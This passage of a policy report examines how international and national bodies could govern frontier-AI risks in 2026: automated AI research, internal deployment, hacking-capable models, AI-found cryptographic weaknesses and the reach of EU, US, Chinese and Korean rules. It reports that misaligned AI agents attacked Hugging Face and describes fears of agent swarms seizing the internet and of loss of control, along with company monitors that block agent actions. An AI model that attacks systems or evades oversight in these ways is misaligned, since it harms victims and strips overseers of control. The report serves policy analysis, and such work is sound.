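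Cunningham and colleagues report that historical studies of software and AI algorithms, including one by Eth and Davidson (2025), find that β is above zero, meaning that progress does not sustain itself without additional feedback. Their own rough estimate of λ divided by β is 1, the boundary between the left-hand and right-hand columns, because the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research have both been roughly tripling each year. The true value may be lower, because total research effort may now be growing much faster than the estimate assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

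Their fuller model drops the assumption that research effort grows in step with A. It measures AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, another score that combines many benchmarks. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point raises it by about 9%, based on the gains AI engineers have reported since coding agents launched. This suggests that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though they think this figure has been rising.

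Jaffe and Sherburn then added their own result to this model, reasoning that better judgment gets more out of every experiment. If AI directed all the experiments and no money went to human researchers, the loop would sustain itself across most of the plausible range for the return to better researchers, which is also uncertain. If a third of the spending still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range. Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations, which assume that what holds for small tasks on one processor also holds for a frontier developer's research.

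### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

Researchers need chips to test ideas in AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs. If experiments take half the time of a research project, making everything else ten times faster would make the project only 1.8 times as fast, and making everything else instant would only double its speed.

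The objection would be decisive if computing power and research labour could not replace each other at all. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate in 2025 how far one can replace the other, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. *TasteVal* partly answers the objection, because a researcher who needs half the computing time to reach the same result has in effect doubled the supply of chips. But its tasks were small and gave quick feedback, and an idea that works on one processor may have to be tested on thousands to confirm that it works at full scale.

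A bottleneck could also appear after a period of rapid growth. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts". AI might greatly improve some parts of training but help little with others, which would then limit overall progress. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can only become twice as efficient. A company with better models can also earn more and buy more chips, although this feedback loop is slower than one that runs through software alone.

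Even if progress later slowed, a spurt could still be dangerous, because a few years' progress in a few months would leave little time to test each model before the next one replaced it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of infected machines. The danger could also build more slowly. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has warned that rare faults in one model could carry over into its successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lost control.

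### The mandate test, before anything has happened

Automated AI research is the hardest of these risks to assign to an international body because no event prompts an agency to act. A self-replicating system crosses borders, the attack on Hugging Face had a victim, and a persuasive chatbot has an audience. But a company may automate its research entirely in its own data centres, with its own staff and an unreleased model, leaving agencies no product to inspect or injury to investigate. By the time someone is harmed, the cause may be a model from several generations earlier.

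UNESCO's non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of AI arguably covers the source of the risk because it applies to research, but it does not specifically address the automation of AI research. States have given no body the task of monitoring how fast developers improve their models, so this risk fails the mandate test at the first question.

Even a body with a clear mandate would have trouble getting information. *When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says evidence on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. METR saw far more than the public did, but only because Anthropic gave it access. Without a Security Council resolution, no international body can require a developer to answer questions about its research or to slow down.

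Money is a smaller obstacle. METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, so keeping a team of that size at each of six developers would take about 15. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic has advertised entry-level jobs at salaries of around $400,000. At that rate, 15 people would cost $6 million a year. A UN agency would find it harder to justify paying such high salaries than to raise the money.

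The long gaps between international bodies' meetings and reports are a serious difficulty. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. Claude went from leading under 1% of Anthropic's research work to leading 26% in six months, so an assembly that met once a year could have missed the whole change. If the main *TasteVal* score kept doubling every three months, it would rise 16-fold between annual meetings. The quality of final results, which is improving more slowly, would rise about 1.8-fold in that time, and almost tenfold in the four years between UNESCO members' reports.

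The UN's scientific panel published a brief on the Hugging Face incident two months after OpenAI disclosed it, and member states can propose a General Assembly resolution at any time. Changing the panel's mandate takes longer. Tony Oweke, who helped secure the panel's creation, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, that states can next review it in 2027 or 2028.

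### The argument over internal deployment

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before releasing it or without ever releasing it. AI rules have mostly focused on products, although some state and EU laws now also require developers to report on internal use.

There are good reasons to regulate how developers use unreleased models internally. Developers can use their strongest models for their own research long before releasing them, and those models may work on the code, data and tests that shape the next generation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on a model that OpenAI never planned to release. A rule that applied only to released models would also give companies a reason to withhold their best ones.

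AI agents already generate far more activity than people can read. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August and that an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 actions. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and roughly 50 of them go to a human reviewer. Anthropic chose these safeguards, which may be adequate, and could change them.

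Developers have reasonable objections. A company has to run a model to learn whether it is dangerous, so requiring approval before any internal use would also delay safety tests. Almost every software company now uses AI to write code, so a regulator would need to distinguish ordinary use from research that could start a feedback loop. Confidentiality is a safety concern as well as a commercial one. Anthropic said its redactions removed information that could speed up other developers, and spies would want an international inspectorate's files on automated research.

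These objections are strong against requiring a licence for every internal use, but much weaker against requiring companies to report a few figures, such as the share of research that AI leads, the rate at which models are improving and the number of serious monitoring alerts. A company could report these without revealing its methods or stopping work, though outsiders would still need some access to check them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

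### The call to "pace the frontier"

In an essay published in September 2026, Amodei asks developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. His two reasons are AI's growing role in building its successors and the Hugging Face incident. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

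Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks an extra year or two would be useful now, because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. His plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic has committed to do whether or not others follow. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, which raises the problem of how to verify limits on training.

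Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed with the call, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. Stokel-Walker writes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed, but notes that none of the three helped work out the details.

Karpf accepts that Amodei is probably sincere but objects that the plan lets the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public, and the plan would require everyone else to undergo the kind of audits Anthropic already had. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that the government requires banks to accept supervisors and can punish a bank that obstructs them. Karpf also argues that evaluators who earn a fraction of what the people around them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and compares them to Arthur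 Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

METR's work at Anthropic that autumn was an early test of this objection. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models and published an estimate less reassuring than the company's own public statement, so it was more independent than Karpf expected. But Anthropic decided what METR could publish and removed most of the best evidence. Karpf's point about authority therefore holds up better than the point about capture.

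Competition makes the second step difficult even for developers who want to slow down, because one that slows alone may fall behind. Anthropic had said earlier in the year that it would slow or pause if the other frontier developers verifiably did the same. But an agreement among rivals to limit progress looks a lot like a cartel, and Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Slowing down would also mean a longer wait for people who need the medicines that Amodei expects AI to produce, and Stokel-Walker notes that some countries gain more than others from a fast pace. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel, told Stokel-Walker that a few companies and the governments that host them hold the power to slow AI development.

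## AI capabilities that affect several sectors at once

Unlike self-replication and the other capabilities described so far, which fall outside every sector, hacking affects nearly all sectors. An AI model that is good at hacking can threaten airlines, hospitals and banks, each through its own weak points. Even without an attacker, if airlines, hospitals and banks all rely on the same AI model, they may all fail when it fails. In both cases, each agency sees the damage in its own field, and nobody is responsible for the total damage.

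### Hacking and Project Glasswing

Several agencies already deal with hacking in their own fields. ICAO requires states to protect critical aviation systems against interference. Since 2021, the IMO has expected shipping companies to manage cyber risk as part of their safety systems, and the IAEA publishes guidance on protecting computers at nuclear plants. These measures apply to defenders and the cybercrime treaties apply to attackers, but neither applies to a developer whose model can find and exploit flaws in all these systems.

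Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Cyber chief* that the country faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. It said cheap technology had left organizations with old weaknesses that AI can uncover.

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The company gave the model only to organizations it selected, so that they could first find and repair flaws in their own software. Early partners in the programme, called Project Glasswing, included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase.

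Starting with big software companies made sense, because fixing a common operating system protects its users everywhere. But hospitals and ports also run specialized software that these companies don't maintain, and Anthropic had no duty to ask the WHO or the IMO which systems mattered most. The head start was also short, because on 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

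The US government soon took over part of the choice. In *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side*, a July opinion essay in PassBlue, former UN official Gabriel Accascina describes how an export-control suspension took Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone. Two weeks later, the Department of Commerce allowed about 100 American institutions to use it. Accascina attributes both decisions to the White House and objects that the approved users were all American, although the technology affects people everywhere.

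### When many sectors depend on one product

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which Microsoft estimated was fewer than 1% of the total. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and banks and some emergency call centres lost service. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. No AI or attacker was involved. Each customer had sensibly bought well-regarded security software, but together their purchases created a weakness that no aviation, health or banking regulator was responsible for.

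Dependence on the same AI model can make several sectors much more likely to fail together. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose aviation, hospitals and payments each have a 1% chance of a major failure in any year. If the failures are independent, all three happen in the same year about once in a million years (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). Suppose all three sectors also use the same AI model, which has a 0.5% yearly chance of a flaw that disables them all. They then fail together about once in 200 years, or 5,000 times as often.

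Each agency would notice little of this change. In aviation, for example, the shared flaw raises the chance of failure only from 1% to about 1.5%. Even if ICAO's members made every other kind of aviation failure ten times rarer, the three sectors would still fail together about once in 200 years.

The illustration exaggerates in one respect, because real sectors have backups and not every hospital would buy the same model. But it also leaves out timing. Independent failures in the same year may be months apart, while a shared flaw can affect every sector on the same day, when each is relying on the others to cope.

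The export-control suspension in 2026 was a mild example of this dependence. The model had no fault, but one government's decision took it away from every user at once. Technical failures could spread in the same way, through a bad update or a trick that gets every copy of a model to ignore its safeguards. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can restore the previous version for all its customers together, which CrowdStrike could not do, but it first has to notice the fault. CrowdStrike's update visibly crashed computers, whereas a model might give slightly wrong advice on drug doses for months before anyone noticed.

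### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Public-key cryptography is one of the most widely used technologies. Each party has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may see. The private key can sign a document, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Working out the private key from the public one requires solving a mathematical problem that should take too long to be practical. If someone finds a much faster solution, every system that relies on that problem, in any sector, is at risk.

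On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics and are meant to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. Both now plan to switch their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

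*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking to two US agencies since the summer about AI's potential to break encryption. The agencies were the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal it, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

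*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. At least one other company, the internet firm Cloudflare, had received a briefing, according to its head, who is quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). The joint statement mentions consultation with the US government but not with any other government or any international agency.

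Public guidance came from national authorities. On 2 December, the NSA advised the operators of American national security systems to speed up their switch immediately. Its advisory lists six actions, beginning with an inventory of where an organization uses cryptography (Robinson, 2026, *NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office say AI firms disclosed*). The NSA called the threat significant, but its joint statement with two other US offices that day said that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Robinson points out that both can be true, since a threat can be serious for secrets that must last for decades without being urgent for everyone. Investors struggled to work out what to believe, and the price of bitcoin plunged. By Saturday, a US official was telling reporters that people did not need to hoard food (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

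Financial supervisors also gave their own advice:

- British regulators urged banks and insurers to make contingency plans but left the existing deadlines unchanged, according to Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026).
- The Bank of England told lenders to switch as soon as possible, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast* (2026).
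- The European Central Bank asked the largest eurozone banks to move faster. Καρδαμπίκης (2026), in *ΕΚΤ*, a Greek news report, puts the cost of upgrading at up to $25 billion.

The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial regulators from the major economies. Its deputy secretary general, Martin Moloney, said it was "not obvious or clear how we get to where we need to". He explained that governments treat cyber risks as a matter of national security and may disagree about what to do, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Global finance watchdogs struggle to mitigate growing cyber risks, official warn*.

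The table shows what could go wrong in several fields if the weak algorithms turned out to be the ones in use there.

| System | What the cryptography proves or protects | What a break could allow | Who sets the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic passports | That a state issued the data on the chip | Forged passports that look genuine to a border reader | ICAO sets the standard, and states hold the keys |
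| Digital health certificates | That a health authority issued the record | Forged vaccination records | The WHO runs a verification network, and states hold the keys |
| Banking and payments | The secrecy and origin of payment messages | Stolen data and forged payments | National and regional supervisors |
| Mobile telephones | The identity of a 5G subscriber | Secret tracking of people | Mainly 3GPP, an industry partnership; the ITU sets the format of many digital certificates |
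| Software updates | That the update comes from its maker | Malicious updates that install as if genuine | Each software maker |

### What ICAO can do about passports

An electronic passport carries its holder's data on a chip, with a digital signature from the state that issued it. To check the signature, border officers need that state's certificate, and ICAO runs a Public Key Directory through which states exchange these certificates. According to an ICAO working paper on quantum computers, an attacker who works out a state's signing key can issue passports that appear cryptographically genuine. Breaking the key of a single chip would affect only the documents that use that key. For this reason, ICAO's *Doc 9303 cryptographic key length review* (2024) suggests that states consider replacing the issuing keys first.

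ICAO cannot replace those keys itself. Hornek (2026), in *ICAO Doc 9303 & Post Quantum Cryptography (PQC)*, describes a system that states manage, with no single authority at the top. ICAO can, however, change the standard, and it is working on this, according to the Secure Identity Alliance's *Preparing for Post-Quantum Cryptography in Identity Documents*. The change will take a long time to reach travellers because many passports are valid for ten years.

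ICAO was therefore already preparing for quantum computers, but it may now have less time than it thought. The public statements do not settle the matter. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography libraries, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. Robinson notes that neither the NSA's release nor its advisory confirms this. Tsai reports that the head of Cloudflare went further and told people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses elliptic curves or RSA, another widely used method. ICAO's standard allows passports to use either method, so a state deciding how urgently to replace its keys would want to know whether one or both are vulnerable.

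Telling ICAO the details would be risky, because its 193 members include governments that would use the weakness to read one another's messages, and anything it told all of them would soon leak. The same is true of any agency with nearly universal membership. Countries could perhaps be warned through such an agency which keys to replace first, without being given the mathematics, but even then attackers would learn where to look.

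Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish migrating to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, but the British timetable allows until 2035 for the full migration. Martin reports that about 70% of ordinary web traffic in Britain already has post-quantum protection, so the gap is less alarming there than it looks. Equipment with built-in keys is harder to migrate. The NSA warned that the signatures on a device's basic software can be difficult or impossible to change after purchase.

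The United States has some control over the source of the risk. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, the NSA is also considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limits on what commercial users can do. Anthropic and OpenAI, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, reply that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Other countries have further reason for unease because the NSA's other main job is to read foreign communications.

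### Whether each sector should manage its own exposure

Sector bodies know their own systems best, so perhaps they should manage their own exposure rather than try to regulate AI models. The passport case supports this view, because it takes specialists to know that a state's signing key matters more than a chip's key. A general AI agency would have to learn this, along with the equivalent for ships, hospitals and power stations. Much of the work of changing cryptographic algorithms is also the same whether the threat comes from an AI model, a quantum computer or a mathematician. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, argues that readiness is better measured by the ability to change algorithms quickly than by faith in any one of them, and each sector can build that ability itself.

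This is mostly right for defence, but less so for shared dependence, because the sector that pays for a precaution may not be the one that benefits. In the earlier illustration, suppose aviation switches to a different model that is just as likely to have a serious flaw. All three sectors would then fail in the same year about once in 13,000 years instead of once in 200. But aviation's own chance of failure would still be about 1.5% a year, so its regulators have little reason of their own to pay for the change. They would also need to know which models hospitals and payment companies use, and ICAO cannot require either to disclose this.

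A sector body also cannot do much about the capability itself. If a model becomes better at hacking, ICAO, the IMO and the IAEA can each ask their members to spend more on cyber defence, but they will be responding separately to the same cause.

### A model that helps with biology, chemistry and hacking

A harder case is a single model that can help someone grow a dangerous pathogen, make a toxic chemical and break into computers. An attacker might hack hospitals to disable them during an outbreak, or hack a supplier to get past its checks on customers.

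The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, even one that is not on the convention's lists because an AI model has just invented it. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals showed that a model could invent such chemicals by having one built to design medicines seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* reports that the model proposed 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers did not make any of them.

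Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit chemical plants and weapons sites, not data centres. A member state can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, but only over a possible breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and training a model for medical research is not a breach. No member state has ever requested one. The OPCW can also name those responsible for some chemical attacks, but only after the attacks have happened.

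The Biological Weapons Convention obliges its members to prevent the development of biological weapons on their territory, but it has no inspectors. The WHO's binding rules require states to report a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. That duty starts with an outbreak or a similar event, which is too late to prevent an AI model from being used to help cause it. The WHO's 2022 framework for the responsible use of the life sciences is only advice.

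A broad reading of the weapons treaties might cover AI models. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to help anyone, in any way, do what it prohibits, and requires them to apply its bans to people and companies on their territory. A government that knowingly let a company sell detailed help with nerve agents would probably be in breach. The case for a breach is much weaker if the developer tries to block such requests and sometimes fails. The convention also gives the OPCW, the agency that implements it, no power to test models, and it does not cover hacking. Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, is broader because it requires every state to have laws that keep chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from private groups. But its committee mostly reviews what states report about those laws, and it cannot test models either.

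Having specialists each assess a model only in their own field could also hide how dangerous it is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack requires skills in biology, chemistry and hacking, and that one group in ten has each skill. If the skills are independent, one group in 1,000 has all three. If a model raises the share with each skill to three in ten, 27 groups in 1,000 have all three. Each expert would report a threefold increase, but the number of groups able to carry out the attack would have risen 27-fold. In reality, groups that have one skill are more likely to have the others, so the increase would be smaller, but probably still larger than any one expert reported.

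Somebody therefore has to test the whole model. Developers can do this, and so can Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which both examine frontier models under voluntary agreements with the companies. A PassBlue essay asks why only two of 193 countries should have this assurance. If the British or American testers found that a model's capabilities were dangerous in combination, they could tell the developer and their own governments. The OPCW could act on the chemical part of the danger only if someone chose to tell it, and even then it could not ask the developer to change the model.

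## Whether national and regional regulators already cover these risks

A government can regulate a company on its own territory without an international agency. If Congress passed the necessary law, American officials could order OpenAI to stop a test without asking any other country. A serious objection to worrying about mandate gaps, then, is that the lack of an international regulator hardly matters if the few jurisdictions that host frontier developers regulate them well.

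The objection is sound only if frontier developers are concentrated in a few places, the laws there cover the source of each risk, the regulators can find out what is happening and act on it, and their actions also protect people in other countries.

### Where the developers are

The developers of the largest models are concentrated in the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions outside those two countries, including the EU, Britain, Japan and India. According to published estimates, no company based in any of the twenty had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations by the end of July 2026. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada train general-purpose models, but below that level. The US and Chinese governments could therefore, in principle, regulate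 every developer above it.

That control does not extend to copies of open-weight models, which anyone can run in any country.

### The European Union's rules

The EU has the most demanding law of any jurisdiction in the study, although no developer above the threshold is based there. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model on the European market. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk". Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to test it, assess and reduce the risks, keep it secure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

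The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice names harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as systemic risks. It also lists self-replication and the automation of AI research among the capabilities that developers should consider as possible sources of risk. A developer that declines to sign, as Meta did in 2025, still has the duties in Article 55 of the AI Act but can meet them another way.

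The EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to correct problems and impose fines, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 of the AI Act for providers of the riskiest models.

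The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A small team can do useful assessments, since METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people. But METR was studying one question at one cooperative company, while the AI Office has to cover every systemic risk at every provider.

A more basic limit is that the Act mostly regulates products. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Signatories to the code are supposed to manage risks throughout a model's life, which helps, but the legal basis for this looks weak when a model never reaches a customer. Withdrawing a model from the European market also would not stop a test on OpenAI's own computers. Brando Benifei, who helped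 steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to 高.

Some people hope that European rules will protect everyone, because developers will not want to build a separate model for each market. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views on this. One is that a company can sell the same model everywhere but give the full documentation only to its European customers. The other is that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so customers elsewhere will get them too. The second view is probably right about safety training, which is expensive to vary by country. It is much less convincing about reporting, because a company can easily notify Brussels of an incident and tell nobody else.

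### California and New York

California hosts several of the leading developers, so its law matters more than a state law usually would. Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. This last duty covers some of what European law leaves out. But each company writes its own framework, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

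Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The definition is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts without injury, but only if it subverts the developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law did not cover the Hugging Face attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

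An earlier bill, SB 1047, might have covered it. It would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho's newspaper that this was a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

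New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with requirements for transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### China and South Korea

China's main rules on generative AI, from 2023, apply to services offered to the public within China. Providers whose services could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules exempt research and development not offered to the public. Loss of control and automated research would probably begin in this exempt work. A government-backed safety framework discusses loss of control but is not binding. China's controls are strongest on persuasion, though they are designed to protect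 the state's control of public debate as much as the independence of people's opinions.

South Korea's AI Framework Act took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to assess and manage the risks of models above a computing threshold, but Schwab and colleagues found that it doesn't name any catastrophic risk or set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. A draft rule may add a reporting channel. Fines are capped at 30 million won (about $20,000), a negligible amount for a frontier developer.

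The table compares the four sets of rules.

| Risk | EU | California | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Listed in the code as a source of risk | Covered only as part of a wider catastrophic risk | No specific duty in the 2023 rules | General duty to manage risk |
| Loss of control | Named in the code | Part of the definition of catastrophic risk; narrow duty to report | Discussed in a non-binding framework | General duty to manage risk |
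| Mass persuasion | Named in the code; some manipulative systems banned | Outside SB 53 | Security assessments and content rules | Duty to tell users they are dealing with AI |
| Automated AI research | Listed in the code as a source of risk | Summaries of risk from internal use | Research not offered to the public is exempt | General duty to manage risk |

Every column in the table has at least one entry, so the objection that national and regional regulators already cover these risks has some merit. But the most specific coverage is in a voluntary code, written by a jurisdiction where none of the leading developers is based.

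### What Washington has done

The US federal government has more power over frontier developers than California does, but Congress has given it few specific duties to use that power. A 2023 executive order required developers to report when they trained very large models and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Congress has since spent much of its effort on pre-emption, or overriding state laws with federal ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", while requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). One safety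 group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

A Senate draft that September would have gone further by giving AI companies a duty of care and letting the government block unsafe models, but it too would have overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That could be a good exchange, since the power to block a model is a stronger safeguard than a $1 million fine, but not if Congress then weakened the federal power or the government rarely used it.

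At the end of September, Congress was at an impasse and Trump still opposed federal legislation, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Instead, on 29 September, Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. The companies promised to adopt internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and set up board committees to read the auditors' reports. The accord does not rule out making these steps law later, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

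Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no mechanism to enforce it. Its reporting is also weak, because audit reports go to a committee of the audited company's own board. Trump did suggest that about ten people would oversee the whole accord.

The strongest evidence that the US government can control developers is the export-control suspension of Anthropic's model and the NSA's reviews of unreleased models, both of which happened outside this accord. No international agency could have acted so quickly. However, these decisions followed no published standard and served American security. A foreign government could not rely on them or appeal against them.

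### Testing by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation know more about frontier models than almost anyone outside the companies, but their access depends on the companies' agreement. As Schwab and colleagues point out, the British institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. It therefore could not delay the release of a model it found dangerous.

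Of the eleven jurisdictions in the study with a body that evaluates AI, only the EU has one that can act on what it finds. Most national institutes are also small. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reports that the members of an international network of such institutes have average budgets of about $10 million and staffs of a few dozen, and that none has a mandate to monitor systems already in use.

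Voluntary testing has some advantages. Companies may share more with a body that cannot punish them, and the institutes could start work without waiting for legislation. The British institute has produced some of the best available evidence on self-replication and persuasion. But voluntary testing is least reliable when a result would cost the company a lot of money, because the company can then withhold its next model from testing.

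### What 144 governance bodies add up to

Schwab and colleagues recorded every provision they could find on assessing risks, evaluating models, banning uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They found 382 provisions in 101 laws, guidelines and strategies, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Of the 136 provisions on evaluating models, six were binding, and only two of those, one in the EU and one in South Korea, applied to the company that built the model.

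These documents name 144 governance bodies. Nine are classed as dedicated AI regulators, but five of those are safety institutes without enforcement powers. Nearly four in five of the 144 bodies existed before governments gave them any role in AI, and these are mostly ministries, financial supervisors, data protection authorities and similar bodies.

Using an existing institution in this way can work well. A bank supervisor already knows the banks, has their data and can cause problems for any that ignore its advice. An expert interviewed for the research said that companies in Japan understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Non-binding guidance may therefore have more effect than its legal status suggests.

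The drawback of relying on existing regulators is that they still focus on the problems they were set up to handle, as specialized agencies do at the international level. A bank supervisor can tell a bank how to use a model, but it usually has no authority over the developer. Existing reporting rules may also miss an AI agent's misbehavior if it doesn't expose personal data, interrupt a service or involve a suspicious payment.

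Prohibitions also mostly target what people do with AI. Of the 127 that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 ban a particular use and only 24 ban a capability. A regulator can test for a capability before release, but can usually enforce a ban on a use only after someone has broken it. More than half of the prohibitions include no method for detecting a breach. None of the twenty jurisdictions has a body responsible for combining incident reports from different developers to look for a common pattern.

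The study leaves out military and national security rules, and it records a body's legal powers but not whether the body uses them. Its categories also come partly from the EU's AI Act, which helps the EU score well. These limits seem unlikely to overturn the main finding, because the shortage of binding duties on developers is so large.

### The Medicare portal

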